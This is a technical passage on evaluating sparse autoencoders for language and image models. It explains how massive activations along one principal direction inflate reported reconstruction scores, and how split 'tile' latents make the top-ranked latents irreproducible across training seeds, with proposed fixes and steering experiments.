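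A norm filter is the better default for chat models. It removes the first chat-template marker if its activation is massive, but keeps later markers with ordinary norms, which a filter by token type would also discard.

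## How outliers distort reported reconstruction quality

High-norm tokens complicate evaluation as well as training. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, and a few tokens or a single direction can account for nearly all of that variance. As a result, two SAEs that reconstruct ordinary activations about equally well can have FVU scores that differ more than tenfold.

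### The choice of baseline

FVU compares an SAE with a baseline that always outputs the mean μ. Dividing the error by the mean squared norm of the activations instead gives a much weaker baseline, one that always outputs zero. The mean squared norm is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Because γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, this equals (γ² + 1)‖σ‖², so

error / mean squared norm = FVU / (γ² + 1)

At γ = 8, an SAE that ignores its input and outputs only μ appears to leave 1/65 (1.5%) of the activations unexplained. At AlphaFold3's γ of about 15, the figure is 0.4%. When γ is below 0.5, the choice of baseline changes the score by at most a fifth. For these figures, γ has to be computed from the activations as scored, without first scaling each token to the same norm.

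Cosine similarity between x and x̂ has the same weakness. If token activations deviate from μ in mostly orthogonal directions, an SAE that outputs only μ has a typical cosine of γ/√(γ² + 1), which is 0.992 at γ = 8. Subtracting μ from both vectors before computing the cosine avoids the problem.

### How a dominant direction hides the rest of the error

Subtracting the mean does not help when most of the variance lies along PC1. Delisle and Tan show how far this can distort FVU by splitting the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole error. The variance splits the same way, with a share w₁ along PC1 and 1 − w₁ elsewhere. Dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance gives FVU_PC1 and FVU_content, and

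FVU_total = w₁·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)·FVU_content

This is exact for any SAE. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, the error along PC1 is less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

For GPT-2, w₁ is 96.85% on the test tokens, so the factor is 31.7. Multiplying the total FVU of 0.0044 by this factor gives 0.141, the measured content FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888% and the factor is about 890, so a total FVU of 0.00037 corresponds to a content FVU of 0.330. The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside one direction.

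| Model | w₁ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The table runs from the best total FVU to the worst. By content FVU, Qwen comes last and Pythia-70M first.

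A useful baseline for Qwen's score is a reconstruction that outputs only the mean plus the correct PC1 component. Its total FVU is 1 − w₁, or 0.0011 for Qwen, so a single number per token explains 99.89% of the variance. The SAE's 64 active latents reduce the remaining error by only two thirds. Total FVU also changes little when the SAE improves. If Qwen's content FVU fell from 0.33 to 0.30, the reported variance explained would rise from 99.963% to 99.966%.

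A content FVU of 0.33 is still better than simpler methods achieve. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with a version of principal component analysis (PCA) that keeps each token's 64 largest components outside PC1. For Qwen, the PCA method's content FVU was 0.47, compared with 0.32 for the SAE on the same activations. For GPT-2, it was 0.36, compared with 0.14 for the SAE.

The factor 1/(1 − w₁) is too large when an SAE reconstructs PC1 badly. In general, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU equals the share of the error outside PC1 divided by the share of the variance outside PC1. For the Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 7, evaluated on all tokens, about half of the error lies along PC1, so the ratio is 175 instead of the predicted 345.

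Content FVU also assumes a single dominant direction. This holds in the middle layer of Pythia-160M, where the second principal component accounts for less than 1% of the total variance, or about 9% of the variance left after removing PC1. But Simon and colleagues found four dominant components in Evo1, so an evaluation of that model would have to project out all four.

### Scores of released SAEs

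Delisle and Tan measured both kinds of FVU for publicly released SAEs, on Wikipedia text in contexts of 128 tokens. The median ratio of content to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. The medians hide large differences between layers:

| SAE | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 1.04 |
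| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.181 | 0.282 | 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 0.124 | 0.274 | 2.20 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 1.36 |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, layer 8, normalized | 0.177 | 0.182 | 1.03 |

The two Gemma-2-9B SAEs have about 16,000 latents each and similar sparsity. The layer 21 SAE has the lower total FVU, but the layer 9 SAE has the lower content FVU. The two Gemma-3-1B SAEs differ widely in total FVU but hardly at all in content FVU, so PC1 accounts for nearly all of the apparent gap. At layers 7 and 13 of Gemma-3-1B, a ratio above 2 means PC1 holds at least half of the variance, even though the evaluation left out start, end and padding tokens.

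Within one layer, the ratio barely depends on the SAE. All four Gemma Scope SAEs tested at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have a ratio of 1.246, although they differ in size and sparsity. Total FVU therefore ranks SAEs for the same activations correctly, as long as they all reconstruct PC1 well. Comparing total FVU across layers, models or ways of preparing the data is misleading.

OpenAI's SAEs take unit-norm tokens as input. For the same SAE, the ratio of content to total FVU is 1.03 when measured on the normalized vectors and 10.9 when measured on the original activations. The huge tokens dominate the variance of the original activations. After normalization, they count only for their share of the data, about 1%, so PC1 accounts for little of the variance.

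Both figures are correct. The normalized score measures how well the SAE reconstructs the direction of a typical token's activation, and the raw score measures how well it reconstructs the vectors that the model actually adds to. Multiplying all activations by a single scalar, as Gemma Scope's training does, leaves FVU unchanged because the scalar cancels, but z-scoring changes it by changing how much each coordinate counts.

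### DINOv2 with and without register tokens

Total FVU can be much worse for a model with fewer extreme activations. In the image model DINOv2, some background patches have enormous norms because the model uses them for internal computation. Register tokens are extra tokens that the model uses for this computation instead, so the patches have ordinary norms.

Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs with 6,144 latents and 32 active latents per patch on DINOv2's patch activations after layer 8. They compared the standard model with a version pretrained with four registers. They also added a register to the standard model without retraining it, by moving the output of selected neurons from the patches to the new token.

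| Model | w₁ | Largest norm ÷ median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DINOv2 | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Output of 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Output of 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Pretrained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Total FVU overstates how much worse the SAE reconstructs content with pretrained registers. It rises from 0.013 to 0.428, a factor of 33, but a factor of about 25 comes from PC1's smaller share of the variance. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from worse reconstruction of content.

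Moving the output of two neurons gives the cleanest comparison because the model's weights stay the same and content FVU hardly changes, yet total FVU rises more than sixfold. When PC1's share falls to 4%, content FVU rises by a quarter or more, possibly because the high-norm patches also had large, repetitive components outside PC1 that were easy to reconstruct. The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

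### Which tokens count, and in how long a text

Excluding high-norm tokens from the evaluation can worsen a score even when the SAE hasn't changed, as with Qwen-Scope at layer 18. Most of the distortion can also remain if the mean still includes those tokens.

For example, in one of Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, their standard SAE had a total FVU of 0.0135 and a content FVU of 0.278 on tokens below ten times the median norm. The two values differ widely even without the huge tokens because Delisle and Tan's FVU measures variance around the mean of the training activations, which include the huge tokens. As in set B, that mean lies far from the ordinary tokens, so they all seem to share a large offset along PC1.

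The ratio between the two scores is 20.6, which equals γ² + 1 when γ is about 4.4. A rough calculation from the number and size of Qwen's huge tokens gives nearly the same ratio. In GPT-2, whose spikes are smaller, the two scores on ordinary tokens were 0.094 and 0.136. Recomputing the mean on only the tokens being scored removes the discrepancy. When Delisle and Tan filtered both the calibration and the test tokens for Qwen-Scope, the ratio at layers 7 and 18 fell to about 1.03.

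Context length changes total FVU because it changes how common tokens with huge activations are. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, on texts of different lengths. Total FVU was 0.024 with 128-token contexts, 0.063 with 512 and 0.119 with 2,049, while content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. Judged by total FVU alone, the SAE would appear to handle long texts five times worse. Leaving out the first position raised total FVU for 128-token contexts from 0.024 to 0.040. In the longest contexts, leaving out 22 end-of-sequence tokens among 100,000 raised it from 0.119 to 0.122.

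Reconstruction loss depends on token position even when special tokens are excluded. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with special tokens masked. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the loss started near zero, rose rapidly over the first few tokens, and kept rising more slowly for residual-stream SAEs before it levelled off. An evaluation on short texts therefore gives more weight to the early positions, where errors are smallest.

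### Averages of ratios and ratios of sums

FVU is the sum of all squared errors divided by the sum of all squared distances from the mean. If you instead compute this ratio for each token and average the results, every token gets the same weight.

Suppose 1.4% of tokens lie at a distance of 3,000 from the mean and the rest at 100. The SAE leaves 1% of the squared distance unexplained on the distant tokens and 20% on the others. Dividing the total unexplained squared distance by the total squared distance gives 2.4%, so the reported variance explained is 97.6%. Computing the unexplained fraction for each token and then averaging gives 19.7%, which lowers the reported figure to 80.3%.

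Huge tokens dominate the average of ratios less easily, but it is sensitive to tokens close to the mean. In the example, a typical squared error on an ordinary token is 2,000. If a token at a distance of 10 from the mean has the same error, its ratio is 20, and one such token in a thousand adds 0.02 to the average. One can also compute the unexplained share for each coordinate and average over coordinates. This limits the weight of each outlier dimension in GPT-2 to 1/768, but gives the same weight to coordinates that barely vary.

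Library users cannot always tell from the documentation which version of explained variance they get. SAELens logs explained variance, normally 1 minus FVU, but Decode Research's guide lists the metric without defining it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the standard SAE benchmark suite, SAEBench, also gives no formula for its explained variance.

Chanin's results suggest that explained variance was computed as a ratio of sums, not an average of ratios. The audit measured how far each metric's scores differ between SAEs, relative to how much they fluctuate between checkpoints of one training run. Mean squared error and explained variance had the same signal-to-noise ratio, 14.2, and in a second experiment they also had the same split between real differences and noise. This would be expected if explained variance were 1 minus the mean squared error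 divided by a constant that is the same for every SAE, as in a ratio of sums. The evidence is not conclusive, because an average of ratios could behave almost identically in a layer without extreme norms. The safest way to check is to read the evaluation code of the installed version.

### Repeatable scores can still miss the point

Reconstruction scores were the most repeatable metrics in the audit. Probing metrics had signal-to-noise ratios of at most 6.6, and several other metrics had ratios below 2. Chanin also tested Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. He trained four variants with three random seeds each, and explained variance ranked them in the same order for every seed.

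Chanin points out that a repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. In all three seeds, the variant with the fewest nested sizes per training step had the highest explained variance, but a different variant scored highest on one of the more reliable probing metrics, which uses five latents per concept.

The audit also provides little evidence about outliers. All its tests of how well metrics distinguish SAEs used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and those SAEs were trained without special tokens. The variance to be explained was the same for every SAE, so PC1's share of it could not affect the ranking. The high repeatability of explained variance therefore supports comparisons within one layer, but not between models.

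### What splice cost adds

Delta loss, the increase in the model's loss when an SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, requires no choice of denominator. Unlike squared error, it weights each error by its effect on the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues used it as their primary measure and fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as their secondary one. Their SAEs for the residual stream had consistently higher delta loss than those for attention or feed-forward outputs, although FVU was roughly comparable. They suggest this is because all later layers read from the residual stream, while a single block's output is only a small part of it.

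Neither total FVU nor content FVU predicts splice cost across the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report SAE results. Their rank correlations with splice cost are −0.08 and 0.15, respectively. Qwen has by far the lowest total FVU, but its splice cost of 0.115 nats is higher than Gemma-2-9B's 0.080. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second-highest splice cost, 0.176. Content FVU measures reconstruction outside PC1 better than total FVU does, but it can't replace measuring splice cost directly.

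The increase in loss from splicing in SAE reconstructions can also understate reconstruction errors. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on a base model to reconstruct activations from its chat version. These SAEs increased the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, but compared less well on FVU. They suggest that the base-model SAEs miss some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. FVU would be more informative for someone studying those features.

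Dividing the loss increase from splicing in an SAE's reconstruction by the increase from deleting the activation lets outliers distort the metric again. Flattening PC1 alone raises Qwen's loss by 5.9 nats, and replacing the whole activation with the mean would presumably raise it at least as much. Against that baseline, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.115 nats preserves at least 98% of the model's performance, mostly because it reproduces the spike. The raw increase in nats, reported with the model's original loss, is more informative.

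### What a report should state

Readers can compare a reconstruction score with others only if the report gives:

- the formula, including the baseline and whether the score is a ratio of sums or an average of ratios
- whether the score applies to raw or normalized activations
- which tokens enter the error, the variance and the mean
- the text, the context length and whether a BOS marker was present
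- w₁ on the evaluated tokens, with both total and content FVU
- the number of latents and the measured L0
- the splice cost in nats, and which tokens kept their original activations.

Such an entry for Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs could read: "The layer 6 SAE has 3,072 latents and an L0 of 64. Total FVU is 0.0044, content FVU is 0.141, and w₁ is 96.9%, all computed as ratios of sums on raw activations around the training mean. The evaluation used 200,000 test tokens from WikiText-103 in contexts of up to 128 tokens, with no BOS marker and with first positions included. Splicing in the reconstructions at all tokens raised the loss on validation text by 0.081 nats, from 3.958."

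## How one dominant direction is split among many latents

A dominant direction affects both an SAE's scores and which latents it learns. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights (seeds) learn partly different latents. Delisle and Tan found that in models with massive activations, the latents that matter most to the language model are less likely than others to recur across seeds, the opposite of what one would expect. Of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 SAE, about 47 have no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

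### Important latents that do not recur

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, usually with five seeds per model. They defined a latent's importance as how much the language model's loss rises when the latent is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE. The table gives sharing rates for nine of the models. Its last column shows the effect of leaving latents that point partly along PC1 out of the ranking.

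| Model | PC1 share of variance | All live latents shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, PC1-aligned latents left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% |
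| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

In the five worst models, 4 to 13% of the top 50 latents are shared, compared with 47 to 63% of all live latents. The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, resembles the smaller Llama, with 38% of its top 50 latents shared and 56% of all its live latents.

The problem is confined to the very top of the importance ranking. In GPT-2, the sharing rate is 5.5% for the top 50 latents, 45.8% for the top 150 and 60.1% for the top 300. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated, at between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. But researchers often start from the top of the ranking when they trace circuits or look for latents to edit.

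Whether a latent recurs depends strongly on its alignment with PC1, measured as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate. Latents above 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten models have none and no model has more than two. In a range between these values, only 0 to 2.6% of latents recur. Delisle and Tan call the latents in this range tiles because together they cover PC1. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and they account for 2 to 66 times their share of the total importance.

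### Two latents in place of one

A simple case shows why the tiles differ between runs. Let v be the PC1 direction, with length one, and suppose that a token's centered activation is exactly av, with a = 3,000. One latent with decoder direction v and value 3,000 reconstructs it perfectly. So do two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides of it. If u is any direction of length one at a right angle to v, their decoder directions are

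d₁ = 0.5v + 0.866u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.866u

When both latents have the value a, their parts along v add up to av and their sideways parts, 0.866au and −0.866au, cancel.

Removing one latent breaks the cancellation, so the reconstruction loses half of its PC1 component and gains a sideways component that the real activation does not have. The squared error is a², three quarters of it sideways. Removing both latents gives the same squared error, all of it along v. When the angle θ between each latent's direction and v is wider than 60 degrees, removing one latent does more damage than removing both. The squared error from removing one is a²/(4cos²θ), or 8.3a² at 80 degrees. A latent that contributes little to PC1 can therefore look very important when it is removed alone.

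The choice of u in this example is arbitrary. Another SAE could use a different sideways direction, u′, at a right angle to both u and v. It would reconstruct the activations just as well, but its latents would have a cosine of 0.25 with the first SAE's, well below 0.7. GPT-2's activations have 767 independent directions at right angles to PC1, so runs with different starting weights are unlikely to use the same ones.

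The TopK loss contains only the squared error, which is zero for both the single latent and the pair. Both also fit within a budget of 64 active latents, so TopK doesn't distinguish them. An L1 penalty does, because the latent values sum to 3,000 for the single latent and 6,000 for the pair (a/cosθ in general). Delisle and Tan prove that the sum of the latent values is never smaller than the length of the reconstructed vector, and equals it only if every active latent points exactly along that vector.

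The equal loss makes a split possible but doesn't explain why training produces one. At the start of training, TopK probably selects the latents whose random encoder directions align best with the spike on a huge token. These latents all receive gradients and learn to reconstruct the spike together. The tile counts partly fit this account. In GPT-2 SAEs, the median count was close to k at k = 32 (35 tiles) and k = 64 (65 tiles), and halving or doubling the number of latents hardly changed it, but at k = 128 the median was only about 70.

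On huge tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B have an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. This probably contributes to Qwen's high content FVU, since more than 40% of its active latents on ordinary tokens point partly along PC1.

Delisle and Tan also initialized one latent's decoder direction to PC1 and then trained as usual. Across ten GPT-2 seeds, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. The SAE tends to keep an aligned latent if it starts with one. But content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the median number of live latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106, so this is a poor remedy in practice.

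### Adding a penalty on magnitude

If TopK allows the split because it ignores magnitudes, a small penalty on magnitudes should make the important latents more reproducible. Delisle and Tan added β times the sum of the latent values to the TopK loss and trained five GPT-2 SAEs at each of four values of β. "Partly aligned" here means an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3.

| β | Top 50 shared | L0 | Content FVU | Partly aligned latents per SAE | Partly aligned latents shared |
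|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 65 | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 97 | 25.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 461 | 63.3% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 1,307 | 71.7% |

Sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the missing magnitude penalty causes the instability. The number of partly aligned latents grew twentyfold, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty did not replace the tiles with a single aligned latent, as the two-latent example suggests it would. Instead, different runs now agreed on the sideways parts of their latents. When Delisle and Tan matched the top 50 latents of two runs and removed PC1 from both directions, the average cosine between the remainders rose from 0.165 to 0.831.

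The penalty has to be tuned for each setup. On Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 was enough to raise sharing from 10% to 94%, while β = 10 cut the number of active latents per token to about 8. In a second GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings, β = 0.3 left only 53 live latents and an L0 of 0.05. Content FVU was 1.00, so the SAE reconstructed nothing outside PC1, but it still explained 95% of the total variance (total FVU 0.046).

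### Which sparsity rules are affected

The comparison across sparsity rules included Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to avoid side effects of the L1 penalty. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation. The thresholds of the JumpReLU SAEs were set from the data on a fixed schedule. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that recur. For this comparison, Delisle and Tan ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared activation, so the TopK figures differ slightly from those above.

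| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

ReLU with L1 avoids the problem in every model. It is the only rule here that penalizes the latent values. The low L0 of its GPT-2 SAEs does not explain this result, because sharing was still 99% when Delisle and Tan repeated the test with an L0 of 60.

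In gated SAEs, the amount of sharing depends on calibration. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%. On GPT-2, adding a penalty of β = 0.1 on the latent values raised sharing from 11% to 92%. This increase came mainly from changes to the parameters that set the size of the values. Sharing was 89% when the added penalty could change only those parameters, but stayed at 10% when it could change only the encoder weights shared with the gate.

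Replacing TopK with ReLU and L1 makes reconstruction worse. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, and calls a latent unstable if it recurs in at most 5% of other runs. At a similar L0, switching from TopK to ReLU and L1 cut the share of unstable latents from 9.8% to 0.3%, but also lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.833. Adding a small magnitude penalty to TopK looks like the better compromise, at least on the two models where Delisle and Tan tuned it.

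### How far the explanation holds

If removing a latent raises the loss because it breaks a cancellation, then removing only the part of the latent perpendicular to PC1 should raise the loss nearly as much. Delisle and Tan tested this on each of the top 50 latents in turn. In GPT-2, removing the whole latents raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats over the 50 tests, compared with 4.71 for removing only the perpendicular parts and 0.06 for removing only the parts along PC1. Removing only the perpendicular parts produced 92% of the full increase in Qwen-2.5-7B, 88% in Pythia-1.4B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

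This shows that the damage does not come from losing PC1, but it does not prove that cancellation is involved, because the figure is about 106% in both Gemma models, where most of the top latents are ordinary ones whose directions are almost entirely sideways. Delisle and Tan's direct measurement is more convincing. For latents with unusually high alignment, they divided the sum of the squared lengths of the sideways parts by the squared length of their sum. Without cancellation this ratio is about 1, and random sets of latents gave 0.89 to 0.99. The aligned latents gave 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen. When Qwen's aligned latents were removed all at once, their PC1 parts accounted for most of the damage (6.1 nats against 0.7 for the sideways parts), as expected if the sideways parts cancel. In GPT-2, however, the sideways parts still did more damage than the PC1 parts, so the aligned latents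 there also carry other information.

The choice of tiles is also less arbitrary in a trained SAE than in the isolated example. Delisle and Tan kept the rest of each SAE fixed and retrained the aligned latents from 40 random starts across eight models. After 5,000 steps, none of the new sets came within 1% of the reconstruction error that the original set reached with the same extra training. The tiles seem to be adapted to the SAE's other latents, although longer training might have closed the gap.

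How serious the problem looks depends on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, where GPT-2's massive activations occur, from the loss used for ranking, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The tiles therefore rank high almost entirely because of one token per text.

Setting a latent to zero is also an unnatural intervention, because a tile is never zero on a huge token in normal use. An alternative is to replace each positive value with another positive value of the same latent, drawn at random from other texts. With this method, top-50 sharing in GPT-2 is 83%, close to the 85% for an SAE trained without PC1. A tile probably has nearly the same value on the first token of every text, so the replacement leaves the cancellation almost intact. Sharing is still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen, so the method does not remove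 the problem in every model. It is still better than zeroing for finding which latents carry information that varies between texts.

Gemma's top latents are highly reproducible when ranked by ablation, which is consistent with its smaller share of variance along PC1. The same relationship holds across layers in Pythia-1.4B, where top-50 sharing is 8% at layer 12, where PC1 holds 93% of the variance, and 96% at the final layer, where it holds 11%. Gemma's top-50 sharing fell, however, when Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the product of their value and the loss gradient, a common substitute for ablation that takes less compute. It dropped from 92% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B and from 87% to 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

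### Seed instability in general

SAEs also differ between seeds for reasons unrelated to massive activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Their criterion was stricter than Delisle and Tan's because it paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and required both the encoder and the decoder directions to agree. They chose a cosine threshold of 0.7 because the similarities fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Massive activations are unlikely to explain the Pythia result, because the spike in that model comes mainly from earlier blocks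 and the output of a single later block contains little of it.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable latents responded mostly to word fragments. Switching off four times as many of them as stable latents, to make up for their lower activity, still damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

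This is compatible with the finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues drew latents at random from each group, so a few dozen latents sharing the dominant direction, among thousands of others, would barely affect the averages. The spike was also probably much weaker in their data. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance, reconstructing it alone would have explained more variance than their SAEs did (0.892).

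Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the general instability to groups of features that share a low-dimensional subspace. They built artificial data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane but represented it with different sets of directions. Tiling also allows many combinations of latents to reconstruct the same thing, but its effects differ because tiles have enormous values and large sideways parts that must cancel.

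Other attempts to make SAEs from different training runs agree therefore address a broader problem. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the squared size of the weights in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. By a strict criterion, the proportion of live latents shared between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but in the SAEs with 40 active latents per input, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained live. They suspect that an SAE with fewer latents would have done about as well. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the linear encoder with a procedure that solves for each input's latent values separately, and reports better agreement between runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies pairs of latents with opposite directions as another obstacle. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends that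 evaluations report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

Removing PC1 does little to reduce sharing among latents overall. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without PC1, the sharing rate for all live latents was between 44% and 68%, about the same as before.

### Leaving aligned latents out of the ranking

For an existing SAE, the simplest remedy is to compute PC1 on a sample of activations and exclude every latent with an alignment of at least 0.01 from the ranking. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of live latents. The 50 most important of the remaining latents recur 77.5 to 96% of the time (last column of the first table).

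Removing any one of these latents has a much smaller effect. In GPT-2, removing one of the new top 50 raises the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for the old top 50. Most of the old increase came from disrupting the cancellation among latents, so the drop reflects little loss of real importance.

The cutoff is less selective in narrow models. In Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, about 2.4% of random directions exceed an alignment of 0.01, so many of the 3.9% of latents excluded there may be ordinary ones. The method also leaves the SAE unchanged, so tiles still make up nearly all the active latents on huge tokens.

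### Editing subject–verb agreement

Reproducible latents are not necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected ranking helps to find latents that control a specific behavior. They used prompts that a model should continue with "is" or "are". Each prompt had a donor version, in which the subject changed between singular and plural, and a control version, in which only another noun changed. From the 50 latents in a ranking, they selected five and moved their values from the donor into the original:

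h′ = h + Σ (zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(original)) dⱼ

Here h is the original activation, and the sum runs over the five latents. An edit succeeded if the model switched to the other verb, and if copying the same latents from the control prompt did not make it switch. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Standard top 50 | Top 50 without aligned latents | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
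| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0% |

In the affected models, the standard ranking did no better than choosing latents at random. Tiles with nearly the same values in both prompts cannot help with this task, because editing them changes almost nothing. With the aligned latents left out, a single latent achieved almost the full effect, and doubling the size of the edit raised success to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen. Replacing the chosen latents with their closest matches from another seed changed the success rates by less than half a percentage point, so the matched latents have about the same effect in both SAEs.

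A second version of the test edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation and gave larger gains. Success rose from 0% to 34% in GPT-2, 67% in Pythia-1.4B and 17% in Qwen. It did not improve in Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard ranking already reached 32%, or in Pythia-6.9B, where every ranking failed. The benefit also depends on the task. When the model had to identify which of two named people receives something, success rose from 0.4% to 12% in GPT-2 but stayed below 4% in every other model, regardless of the ranking used to choose the latents.

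## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

The latents that rebuild PC1 on huge tokens can be silent on almost all other text. Most SAEs also contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers disagree about whether these are faults of training or signals that the model carries. An SAE is supposed to find things that are absent from most tokens, and the tokens on which a dense latent fires often have nothing obvious in common. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in April 2025 that it had often assumed such latents were noise or background activity, and a team at Google DeepMind changed its training loss to suppress them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect signals that really are present on most tokens. (This is a different Sun from those who studied massive activations.)

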